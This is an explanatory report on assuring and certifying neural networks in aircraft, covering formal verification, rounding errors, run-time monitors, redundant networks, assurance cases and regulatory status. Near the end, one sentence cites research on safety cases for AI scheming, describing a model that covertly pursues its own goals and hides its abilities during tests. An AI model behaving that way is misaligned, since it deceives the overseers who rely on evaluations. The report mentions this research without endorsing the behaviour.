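One competition task concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A second network generates each image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The problem therefore has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, which makes it about as small as ACAS Xu. For each range of inputs, the tools had to prove that the steering command stayed within a given margin of a simple linear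 formula, or find a counterexample. In 2025, six of the seven tools solved all 60 problems, proving 59 and finding one counterexample.

The proof covers every image the generative network can produce within those ranges. If the network cannot generate images of a wet taxiway, the proof does not cover wet taxiways, whatever values the two extra numbers take. The developers have to show that the generated images match what the real camera would capture, and their evidence is again a comparison with a sample of real images.

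Another task replaces learned images with a geometric model, which uses a dense three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes to calculate how each pixel can change as the camera moves. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the task's 100 problems, but the camera moved only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre or turned by angles such as 0.00025°. An aircraft on approach covers more than a metre between frames, so a proof for a whole approach would need to combine an enormous number of such small ranges of movement or use much better bounds.

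### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most of these proofs treat the network as a formula on real numbers, but the aircraft's computer rounds each result. In a common 32-bit format, for example, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the sum is rounded to 100 million. Doing the subtraction first gives the correct answer, 1. Two computers that add a neuron's inputs in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same weights, and a network proven to satisfy a property in exact arithmetic may violate it when it runs on the aircraft.

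The organisers ran into this problem in 2025, when some counterexamples worked on one type of hardware and failed on another. For 2026 they tested each counterexample with a fixed version of the software that runs the networks. They still awarded points for a counterexample whose output missed the required limit by no more than 0.0001, but did not treat it as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that for such borderline cases, any definition of a valid counterexample depends on how a computer runs the network.

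Verification tools round their calculations too. Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations from the originals if the error exceeded one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, is designed to stay sound despite rounding on an ordinary processor.

To rely on a proof, the developers therefore have to verify the arithmetic that the aircraft will use, or show that rounding cannot change the conclusion. Ruling out an effect from rounding is easy for the network that computes distance from the centreline, because its proved limit of 1 is well below the required 1.5 and rounding errors in so few operations could not add up to the difference. If a large network satisfies a property only narrowly, the proof has to account for the number format and the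 order of operations on the aircraft's processor, and the developers may have to repeat the proof when they change the processor.

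## Redundancy and run-time monitors around a learned component

A developer who cannot prove that a runway detector is right for every image can design the aircraft so that the detector's mistakes do little harm. The usual method is *run-time assurance*, in which a simpler, conventional program monitors the network in operation and switches to a conventional backup when something goes wrong. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents this as a practical complement to testing and verification, which cannot cover everything a system will meet in service.

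### Network, monitor, switch and backup

The pattern goes back to the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. On an approach to a runway, it could work like this:

1. The network processes a camera image and proposes a position for the aircraft relative to the runway.
2. A monitor compares this position, or the aircraft's actual movement, with limits that engineers fixed in advance.
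3. A switch passes the network's position to the autopilot as long as the limits hold.
4. Otherwise, the switch selects a backup, such as a conventional program that makes the aircraft climb away for another attempt.

The monitor, the switch and the backup must then meet the software level of the whole function. Engineers write these parts from requirements, so they can trace, review and test them under DO-178C. In principle, the network can have a lower level as long as it cannot disturb the other parts, for instance by using processor time that the monitor needs. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests on small unmanned aircraft in which the safety functions ran independently of the unassured autopilot.

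The standards body ASTM International published a standard practice for this pattern, F3269, in 2017. The first edition was for unmanned aircraft, while the title of the 2021 edition refers to aircraft systems in general. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains that the aim is to let a manufacturer keep changing the complex function without having the whole aircraft certified again, which could happen if the FAA accepts monitors built to the standard. This would suit a network that its developers expect to retrain.

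*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a design is safe under a few assumptions. The monitor must never approve an unsafe action. There must be a set of states in which the backup always has a safe action that keeps the vehicle within the set. If the vehicle starts in this set, every action the switch lets through is safe, whatever the network does.

The second assumption means the monitor has to act early. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second on a runway whose edge is 10 metres from the centreline. If it veers 30° off course, it moves sideways at 2.5 metres per second. A backup that needs two seconds to stop the aircraft should take over before the aircraft is 5 metres from the centreline.

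Cofer lists four things that a monitor can observe. The examples here are for a runway detector.

| What the monitor observes | Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The network's input | A kind of image on which the network does badly | Low sun or haze |
| The network's internal state | A pattern of active neurons associated with errors | Neurons behave as they did on earlier misses |
| The network's output | An impossible or inconsistent answer | The runway jumps 50 metres sideways between two frames |
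| The aircraft | A safety limit is close | Satellite positioning shows the aircraft leaving the approach path |

Only the last of these observes the danger itself. The others look for signs that the network may be wrong, and a monitor that relies on them will miss some mistakes. If a network makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 flight hours and the target is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the monitor can miss no more than one dangerous mistake in a million. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, a team would have to test the monitor on about three million such mistakes, and it would have to catch them all. For a monitor that checks an exact limit with a dependable sensor, engineers can rely on proof and analysis instead.

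### Two channels that fail together

Another option is to run two networks and compare their answers. If each fails on one flight in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail on one flight in a million. In general, the calculation is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

and the result depends heavily on the last term.

| How often the second network fails when the first does | Chance that both fail on a flight |
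|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 (independent) | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 time in 100 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 time in 10 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Always (identical copies) | 10⁻³ |

Networks developed independently can still fail together, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose that 1% of flights end in thick haze, that each of two networks fails on a tenth of those flights, and that neither ever fails in clear air. Each network then fails on one flight in 1,000. Even if their failures in haze are independent of each other, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ of all flights, a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

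John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence on hand-written software in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, all from the same specification. Most were very reliable, and six handled a million random inputs without a failure. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of those inputs, about ten times as many as independence would predict. Different programmers had made equivalent mistakes in the harder parts of the problem.

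Some of the clearest measurements of how often neural networks make the same errors come from language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A monitor that compares two networks would miss identical wrong answers, because it can detect an error only when the outputs differ. Developers of runway detectors would have to measure how often two detectors fail on the same approach, because the 60% figure does not show this.

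Measuring how often the second network fails when the first does takes many flights. Suppose each flight lasts one hour and the first network fails once per 1,000 flights. The target for a major failure is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, so the second network may fail in at most 1 in 100 of the cases where the first does. To show this with 95% confidence, a team would need to see about 300 failures of the first network, with the second giving the right answer every time. That would take about 300,000 flights, as many as testing the pair as a single system. Redundancy can make failures rarer, but it saves no testing unless there is other evidence that the networks fail independently.

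### The Runway Sign Classifier

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich and NASA Ames worked through both the single-network and the two-network case, using a hypothetical system that finds and reads airport signs during taxiing. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel consider three uses for the system. If it only reads signs out to the pilot, a failure is minor and Level D is enough. If it automatically brakes the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign, they assign Level C. If it guides an aircraft without a pilot, it needs Level B or A.

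Their argument for Level D builds on the earlier paper in which Dmitriev and colleagues treated a trained network as a set of low-level requirements, because its arithmetic is exact enough to code from. Nobody can trace those requirements to anything or review them in the usual way, but neither problem prevents compliance because Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements and requires no structural coverage. The written requirements and the training images together serve as the high-level requirements, which the team can review and test against.

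The team trained and tested the network with 500 images from a flight simulator and about 50 real ones, taken mostly from cockpit videos on YouTube. The network had to detect at least 95% of signs correctly, and it detected over 99% in the combined test images. However, there were only about 200 test images, and even a perfect score on that many independent images would be consistent with a failure probability of 1.5%. The team also retrained the network several times after studying its test failures. The study makes a good case that a team can meet the Level D objectives with a network, but its test results are weak evidence of how often the network would fail in service.

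Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, then designed a version for Level C. It uses two networks with different designs. Different people developed them in different programming languages and trained them on images from different flight simulators. A monitor compares their results and passes on the first network's answer if both report the same type of sign and their boxes overlap enough. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid. Dmitriev and colleagues argue that each network then needs only Level D, while the system as a whole keeps Level C.

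They analysed 23 objectives that Level C adds. By their count, they met 14 directly, covered four by testing the network model instead of the final program, and justified five by the two-network design. Their detailed table assigns only four to the design:

- reporting derived low-level requirements to the safety assessors
- tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones
- covering the low-level requirements with tests
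- covering every statement of the code with tests

The fifth concerns how parts of the code exchange data and control each other. The study left it out because conventional methods can handle it.

All four checks help developers find missing or unintended behaviour before the aircraft flies. A comparison between networks can catch such behaviour in flight, but only if the second network does not share it. Dmitriev and colleagues did not measure how often both networks make the same mistake. The two sets of images came from different simulators, but the requirements prescribed the same three airports and the same kinds of weather for both, so a type of sign missing from those airports could confuse both networks.

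The monitor also tolerates large disagreements. It measures overlap as the area that two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover, and accepts anything above 0.32. Two boxes of equal size pass if they share just under half their area. The team chose this limit to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, not by working out how large an error would be dangerous. When the monitor rejects an answer, the automatic brake gets no sign information, so frequent disagreement would leave the aircraft without that protection.

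### Monitoring a network that steers on the ground

Boeing's experimental *TaxiNet* is the best-studied example of run-time assurance around a learned component in aviation. The network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle, and a simple controller then steers. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

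Cofer's design at Collins Aerospace estimates the same distance in three conventional ways, using satellite positioning, a program that looks for the painted line, and acceleration measurements. A selector uses whichever estimate appears most reliable at the time. If the aircraft seems likely to stray too far, the system slows or stops it. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

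To test the design, the team deliberately trained a network badly, using only morning images, and ran it in a simulator set to four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. They did the same for a network trained only on afternoon images and run at noon. Cofer shows individual runs with a known defect, so the results demonstrate that the mechanism works but don't give a failure rate.

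Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, trained the monitor itself on 500 simulated runs. Their first version was a decision tree that used the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. It mostly raised alarms on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow caused the network to make errors. But in many simulations the aircraft still left the runway near markings where black skid marks covered the centreline. Skid marks were not among the monitor's inputs. The researchers added them in a second version, which handed control to the backup after the aircraft had driven over skid marks for ten time steps. They found the gap because they saw the aircraft leave the runway, and a monitor built this way may have other gaps that no simulation has exposed.

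*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for a monitor that checks the network for internal neuron values that tended to accompany errors of more than a metre or 5°. If an image fails the check, the camera takes another, and after several failures in a row the system stops.

| | All images | Images that passed the check |
|---|---|---|
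| Number of images | 11,108 | 9,125 |
| Position in the correct zone | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading in the correct zone | 70.0% | 76.0% |

The check improved accuracy, and a mathematical model of the whole system gave a lower probability of the aircraft leaving the taxiway when the check was used. But about three quarters of the position errors and two thirds of the heading errors still passed the check. Many of these may be harmless, because the zones are coarse and the network's estimates almost never placed the aircraft on the wrong side of the centreline.

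The same model gave a very small probability of an unnecessary stop because it treats each image as passing or failing independently of the others. About 18% of images fail the check, so five failures in a row would happen about once in 5,400 attempts. But successive images share the same light and stretch of taxiway, so a real aircraft could stop far more often. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that conditions in service match those in the data.

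Boeing (2025) has since demonstrated automated taxiing with a real Cessna at a NASA site in California. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that the project with EASA uses machine learning and is meant to establish what regulators should require.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector, like the one Daedalean built for its landing system, monitors the network's input. It can miss an image that the network cannot handle and let the network act on it, or it can raise a false alarm and take a working network out of use.

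False alarms add up quickly because a camera takes many images. At its chosen threshold, Daedalean's detector rejected 3.6% of valid runway images, which would be about 19 of the 540 images in a 90-second approach. Dangerous errors should be much rarer. Suppose a network is badly wrong on one image in 10,000, and a detector catches 95% of those images but rejects 1% of the good ones. In a million images, the detector catches 95 errors, misses five and raises about 10,000 false alarms. The developers could require several rejections in a row before switching to the backup, but this delays the response to a real error.

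An unfamiliar image is also not necessarily dangerous. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal point out in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) that many perception errors do not seriously affect the whole system. They used a simulator to find the situations that would eventually take a TaxiNet aircraft off the runway, and trained a detector on the images from those situations. The detector identified such failures better than methods based on the network's prediction error or uncertainty.

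They also give a statistical guarantee on the share of failures that the detector catches, but it holds only if new images resemble those used to calibrate the detector. The detector predicted failures poorly on a runway with yellow lines, which were missing from its training data. A learned detector can therefore fail on the inputs it is meant to catch. *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to learn monitors that take the surrounding conditions into account. But developers still need the same kinds of evidence for a learned monitor as for the network it monitors.

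### Can a monitor be simpler than the network?

A conventional monitor avoids this problem, but it needs an exact rule to check. Goodloe notes that a program can check in flight whether an aircraft stays inside a permitted area, but not whether a network has correctly recognised a bluebird. If engineers could write a program that correctly judged every box a runway detector draws, they could use it instead of the network to find the runway. Cofer also asks whether monitors and backups can be easier to verify than the network. AVSI (2020), an aerospace research cooperative, posed as a research question whether Simplex monitors can work for all uses of machine learning, and when they cannot.

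The reply is that checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. de Niza, Andersson and Moreno describe small components called enforcers, which judge only whether an output is safe. Bansal and colleagues give a practical example for self-driving cars. A network identifies objects and plans a route, while a conventional program uses laser measurements to check only whether something is in the way. At a distance *x*, this program is guaranteed to detect any obstacle whose height *y* satisfies

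*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the program's settings. With *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.2 metres, for example, it would detect anything at least 70 centimetres tall at a distance of 50 metres. It does not have to know whether the obstacle is a child or a dustbin. The guarantee also sets a maximum speed, since the car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain.

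The original design makes the car cautious because its only response to a failed check is a full stop. Bansal and colleagues therefore have the monitor report the violated limit to the network and request another plan. The new plan has to pass the same check, so the guarantee still holds, and the car stops only if the second plan fails too.

A runway detector could have a similar monitor, which compares its output with satellite positioning and a database of runways. If the satellite position is accurate to 10 metres, the monitor can reject a box around a motorway 300 metres away, but it cannot detect a 5-metre error in the network's position just before touchdown. The network is useful because it is more precise than the monitor, but for the same reason the monitor cannot detect the network's small errors. If an error of that size could destroy the aircraft, the developers need either strong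 evidence about the network itself or a more accurate independent sensor. With such a sensor, the aircraft might need the camera only as a second source.

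## Assurance cases for learned components

A manufacturer may have a test score on held-out data for its runway detector, proofs of a few properties, and a monitor that checks the detector's position outputs. The manufacturer still has to explain why all this makes the aircraft safe enough. An *assurance case* is a written, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers often call it a safety case.

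### Claims, arguments and evidence

Rushby describes three elements of an assurance case. The *claim* is the statement to be justified, such as "the detector misleads the pilots less than once in 100,000 flight hours". The *evidence* consists of facts about the system, such as test results. The *argument* is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim, usually in steps that each justify a smaller claim.

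The *context* specifies what the claim is about, such as the aircraft type, the version of the network and its operational design domain. An *assumption* is something the argument relies on. For example, an engineer might argue separately that a component is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between the two. Rushby points out that this assumes there are no other modes.

A test result has none of the structure of an assurance case. In *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance*, McCardel, Holloway and colleagues (2023) argue that something can be evidence only for a particular conclusion. For example, a rock on the floor beyond a broken window could be evidence that it broke the window or that it scratched the floor. Either conclusion also depends on other beliefs, such as the belief that the rock was not already there.

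To find these hidden beliefs, McCardel and colleagues suggest imagining a well-informed opponent who accepts the fact but rejects the conclusion. The engineer asks what else the opponent might believe, then extends the argument to answer that belief. The argument is usually still not a proof, and they warn against forcing it into one because that generally requires a premise that claims too much.

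### A small case for the runway detector

Suppose the detector only advises pilots in clear daylight. For this use, Balduzzi and colleagues classed wrong guidance without a warning as major, so the claim is that it happens less than once in 100,000 flight hours. The evidence is a held-out test of 10,000 independent approaches in which the detector always drew an acceptable box. An opponent could accept that result and still reject the claim for at least five reasons.

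| Objection | Claim the developers must add | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The test was easier than real flying | The test approaches represent operation | Comparison of airports, light and weather with airline records |
| The score counts the wrong errors | The metric tracks the hazard | Analysis of how errors in the box change the computed position |
| The labels and the network share mistakes | The labels are correct | Comparison with satellite positioning |
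| The aircraft carries something different | The installed network behaves like the tested one | File comparison, and repeated tests on the aircraft's computer |
| The network will still fail sometimes | The system detects the remaining failures, or the aircraft can tolerate them | Tests of the monitor, and the safety assessment |

The metric can be misleading even if every label is right. Developers of object detectors often accept a box if its overlap with the correct one, measured as the area they share divided by the area they cover together, is at least 0.5. A box that is centred on the runway but twice as wide scores 0.5. So does a box of the right size shifted sideways by a third of its width. On a runway 45 metres wide, the shifted box could put the aircraft 15 metres off the centreline, only 7.5 metres from the edge.

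Comparing files is also not enough to support the claim about the installed network, because the network could use different weights even if the file on the aircraft were a perfect copy. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, describe an automated check of the source code of YOLO, a widely used object detector, which found many places where the program released memory without checking that it was valid to do so. They warn that the program could load incorrect but plausible weights as a result.

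Even if the first four added claims are true, the test is not strong enough. It gives 95% confidence that the detector fails on fewer than 3 approaches in 10,000. With one approach per one-hour flight, this is 30 times the target, so the monitor must miss no more than 1 in 30 of the dangerous errors. Engineers could feed it 90 wrong positions. If it caught them all, the 3/*N* rule would support that figure with 95% confidence, and

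3/10,000 × 1/30 = 1/100,000

Each factor allows for a 5% chance that its test was misleading, so confidence in the product is only about 90%. The calculation also assumes that the 90 invented errors resemble the ones the detector would make. If the engineers tried only errors of 300 metres, they would learn little about errors of 15 metres.

A formal proof must also support a specific claim in the assurance case. Khlaaf and Ryan find it unclear which safety claim a proof about small changes to one image would support, because nobody can predict all future images. For the runway detector, such a proof could support a claim that camera noise of a certain size does not change the detector's output for that image. It would not help to show that the test approaches are representative of those flown in operation.

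### AMLAS

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (*Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*), a general method for building assurance cases for learned components. It divides the work into six stages. For each stage, it describes the activities and the records to keep, and provides a template for that part of the argument.

| Stage | Work | In the runway case |
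|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Take the component's safety requirements from the system-level assessment and describe where it will work | The detector must not mislead the pilots within the operational design domain |
| Safety requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements for performance and robustness | Largest allowed sideways error, in clear air and in light haze |
| Data management | Specify and collect relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data | Enough approaches for each kind of airport and light |
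| Model learning | Train the network, test it internally and record the reasons for design choices | Choose between candidate detectors |
| Model verification | Check the chosen network independently against its safety requirements | Test on approaches the developers have never seen |
| Model deployment | Integrate the network, test the whole system and plan for wrong outputs | Test the detector with its monitor and on the aircraft's computer |

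AMLAS separates development data, internal test data and verification data, which correspond roughly to a training set, a validation set and a test set. The developers must not have access to the verification data, and the people who verify the network record how they stayed independent.

Tests are supposed to include difficult cases, such as those near the edge of the operating conditions. These cases do not give a failure rate, so a team that needs one also has to test a representative sample.

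AMLAS sets no universal threshold for performance or the amount of data. Developers must argue that their component's performance and data are sufficient for the system, and someone must judge that argument.

### The Overarching Properties

Another approach starts with the properties a product must have, whatever technology it uses. The *Overarching Properties* grew out of a workshop that the FAA sponsored in December 2015. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) explains the three properties. They are meant to be sufficient for approval, so a product with all three should have no defect that would justify rejecting it.

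| Property | Meaning | A question about the runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The recorded requirements correctly and completely express what the product should do, including what safety and regulation demand | Do they say what to do when no runway is in view? |
| Correctness | The product meets those requirements in foreseeable operating conditions | Does it find runways in the light and weather it will meet? |
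| Innocuity | Any part of the product that the requirements do not call for has no unacceptable impact | Could its response to motorways cause harm? |

*Innocuity* addresses unspecified behaviour. Holloway explains that it is included because developers may reuse an existing part that does more than the new product needs, and because they add derived requirements that could introduce a danger. The property allows these additions if they do not compromise the safety assessment. A neural network may have no separate extra part to check, because the weights it uses to detect runways may also respond to motorways.

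Holloway acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown that the three properties are sufficient. It is also hard to decide whether a product has them. The working group spent most of 2017 and 2018 trying to write criteria for deciding this, but case studies exposed flaws in them, and the group turned to explicit arguments instead.

The lack of criteria drew criticism. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) considers the properties too abstract to be a complete means of compliance without refinement. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a literature review, adds that they are harder to enforce without a clear checklist, and found no sign that they were widely used at the time.

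Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, reply that the abstraction is deliberate, because it lets engineers apply the properties to technologies that existing standards do not cover. They also warn against simply replacing the properties with familiar machine-learning goals. How well a network must handle new images is part of its requirements and so concerns intent, while testing whether the network meets those requirements concerns correctness. Innocuity requires a further argument that the system stays safe when an image is outside what the team tested.

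### Two studies for the FAA

Engineers at General Electric applied the properties to neural networks in two FAA-sponsored studies, neither of which is FAA policy. In *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023) used the example of a backup battery that powers the flight recorder for several minutes if the normal supply fails. One network estimates the battery's charge and another estimates its health. These estimates reduce unnecessary charging and discharging. The effects of a failure are minor, so the system is Level D.

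In one design, a filter in front of each network blocks readings unlike those in the network's training data. The designers listed premises that, if true, would show that the filter and network together have each required property.

| Property | Main premises | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements cover every relevant need, and someone can verify them; the training data contain no malicious or incorrect examples; the design deals with abnormal inputs | At Level D, the study drops the premise about training data |
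| Correctness | The developers used the intended training data; the final test data represent operation; the component passes its tests, including those with abnormal inputs | It may be impossible to guarantee that the test data represent operation |
| Innocuity | The safety assessment identifies every failure mode that could have an unacceptable impact, and the requirements mitigate them all | Nobody can isolate the parts of the network that the requirements do not need |

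Paul and colleagues dropped the premise about training data because they regard such data as roughly equivalent to low-level requirements, and DO-178C does not require anyone to review the quality of those requirements at Level D. Their case therefore rests on a choice that DO-178C does not explain. They say this reliance on DO-178C is something to improve.

Representative data was a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. The charge network was trained on data from one battery and tested on three others, a small sample of the batteries an airline would use. Some claims in the finished assurance case also had no evidence yet.

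They call their argument for innocuity an ad hoc solution. Without examining the network's unneeded behaviour, they reason that if the team has found every dangerous failure mode, and the product meets requirements that deal with them all, then nothing dangerous can be left. This is logically sound, but finding every failure mode is the original problem of unspecified behaviour in another form.

Daw and Holloway report that later work on the battery-health network established innocuity but could not fully show intent or correctness, because the data were not representative enough. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 argument, which derives innocuity partly from correctness. Innocuity would have to rest on some other reason to believe that the network's mistakes are harmless, such as protection elsewhere in the system.

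The next study concerns a much more dangerous function, lining an aircraft up with the runway's centreline after touchdown. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) invented a system to do this. Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. A flight management computer combines the three results and sends commands to the autopilot. Incorrect steering is catastrophic, so the system is Level A.

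The example uses public data from a simulated Cessna on one runway, with images from only the right-wing camera. Processing shrinks each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The selected network was trained on about 179,000 images taken in four kinds of light. On test images, its average squared error was 2.7 under overcast skies, 3.2 in the morning, 3.7 in the afternoon and 15.7 at night. These figures add the error in distance to the error in heading, so they do not show how often the aircraft would leave the runway. They also provide no evidence about other runways or views from the other two cameras.

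The higher level required a change in the argument for innocuity. Engineers expect a network to be wrong on an occasional ordinary image, but at Level A such a mistake could destroy the aircraft. Paul and colleagues therefore count any behaviour that could contribute to a system failure as a failure condition, even if the network meets its own requirements. The network cannot detect such a mistake, so they rely on the components that receive its output to handle it.

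Paul and colleagues' example is a requirement that the flight management computer announce a failure when all three inputs disagree for ten cycles in a row. The computer would give no warning if two or three networks agreed on the same wrong position, as they might at night if they learned from the same images. If the computer ran ten cycles a second, an aircraft rolling at 50 metres per second and pointing 5° off the centreline would move more than 4 metres sideways before the announcement. The announcement also does not steer the aircraft, and one version of the system has no human to take over. They present the three-camera design only as a simple illustration.

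The sample requirements also have gaps. They require each network to output the aircraft's heading relative to the runway, but set no limit on the error and omit the distance from the centreline, which the system also needs. Another requirement is that the training images include every known variation that could affect the output. A team could meet this requirement and still get a network that handles those variations badly, because it applies only to the training data and not to the network's performance. Paul and colleagues excluded the quality of that requirement from their study.

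According to the study, it is hard to prove that a safety assessment has identified every failure condition. The study also leaves open how to define an abnormal image for the input filter, measure a network's failure probability, test whether data are representative, and detect failures in operation. It is useful because it states what a Level A case would have to establish, but it does not provide such a case.

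Späth, Varchev and colleagues (2025) applied the properties to other learned systems in *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification*. They wrote arguments for three published aviation applications, which Daw and Holloway identify as landing guidance, collision avoidance and engine monitoring. The arguments shared some features, but their strategies differed with the technology and its use. For collision avoidance, they could combine formal proof with protection in operation, while the landing system's case relied on data quality, performance measures and the detection of unfamiliar images. Späth and colleagues think regulators could compare such arguments from different applicants and gradually identify good practice.

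### Criticisms and Assurance 2.0

Safety cases have failed before. In September 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a recently completed safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that it had missed the danger that led to the fire. Many of the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for over 30 years, and they treated the case as paperwork.

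Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that *confirmation bias* is a serious weakness of safety cases, because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She recommended that they instead try to show how the system could be unsafe. She also complained that papers about safety cases mostly gave opinions or explained how to write them, without data on whether safety cases work.

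It is also unclear how much confidence a finished case deserves. Rushby found no satisfactory or generally agreed way to assess arguments that fall short of proof. If each of the five added claims in the runway case has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false can range from 5% to 25%, depending on how often they are false together. Graydon and Holloway reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and showed that these methods can give implausible results.

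Supporters can reply that prescriptive standards lack data too, since Graydon and Holloway found little compelling evidence that those work either. Critics can at least challenge an explicit argument. A sceptical reader of the Nimrod safety case could have asked why 30 years of flying ruled out a fire. But this helps only if someone with enough knowledge and independence asks such questions.

In *Assurance 2.0*, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, developers and reviewers search systematically for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons why a claim in an assurance case might be false or a step in its argument might not hold. They record and investigate each one, then refute it with evidence, change the system or the argument, or accept it as a residual doubt if its possible consequences are small enough. The aim is a case in which no credible new information would change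 the decision.

A reviewer of the runway detector might object that none of the test approaches has snow on the runway markings, although the airline is about to open winter routes. The developers cannot refute this with the existing test score. They would have to collect new data, exclude snow from the operational design domain, or show that the monitor handles it. The objection and the response stay in the assurance case so that the next reviewer can check the response.

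Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence that distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Suppose an unsafe detector would pass an easy test 60% of the time and a safe one 99% of the time. An assessor who began with even odds should be only about 62% confident that the detector is safe after it passes, because 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.60) ≈ 0.62. If an unsafe detector would pass a harder test only 5% of the time, and a safe one still 99%, a pass would raise that confidence to about 95%.

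Recording defeaters guards against bias better than asking people to be objective. Still, reviewers can record only the defeaters they think of, and a network may fail in a way nobody anticipated. There is also little evidence so far that teams that search for defeaters build safer systems than teams that do not.

### Arguments and prescribed objectives

A manufacturer that follows DO-178C knows from the start which objectives it must meet, and negotiates with the regulator mainly over how to meet them. Daw and Holloway think this works well for mature technologies, where experts agree on the objectives. For a new technology, the manufacturer also has to propose the objectives and justify them. The manufacturer then has more freedom, but the regulator has a harder job, because it has to judge an unfamiliar argument instead of checking whether the manufacturer has done the agreed work.

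Both General Electric studies propose combining the two approaches, keeping DO-178C for the conventional software and using the Overarching Properties for the parts that contain a network. Luettig and colleagues applied the properties to a system that detects aircraft peripherals automatically, and also tried EASA's guidance on it. According to Daw and Holloway, applying the properties exposed difficulties that other approaches had left implicit in defining the operational design domain and verification coverage.

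Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models have no equivalent of DO-178C, and several researchers have proposed that they write safety cases. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, start from unacceptable outcomes and ask how each part of a system could cause them, much as aircraft safety assessors do. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, cite aviation and nuclear power as precedents but caution that the methods for gathering evidence about these models are far less mature. In *Towards Evaluations-Based Safety Cases for AI Scheming* (2024), Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues consider a model that covertly pursues its own goals and deliberately hides its abilities during a test. Engineers testing an aircraft's runway detector may have to worry that the test is too easy, but they do not have to consider this kind of deception.

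## What regulators accept for learned components in 2026

By early December 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA had final rules for neural networks on aircraft. A manufacturer can still apply for approval, but it has to agree with the regulator on what evidence its project needs. EASA considers only networks up to Level C, and the FAA has begun with a Level D network.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes EASA's approach as top-down, because the agency writes general objectives before approving the first products, and the FAA's as bottom-up, because it works through individual applications and expects general standards to follow. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would all benefit from a common approval process.

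### EASA's learning assurance

EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024, warning that the objectives in it are not yet definitive guidance. EASA still uses them as the basis for *special conditions* and *certification review items*, documents that set out what an applicant has to show for a particular project.

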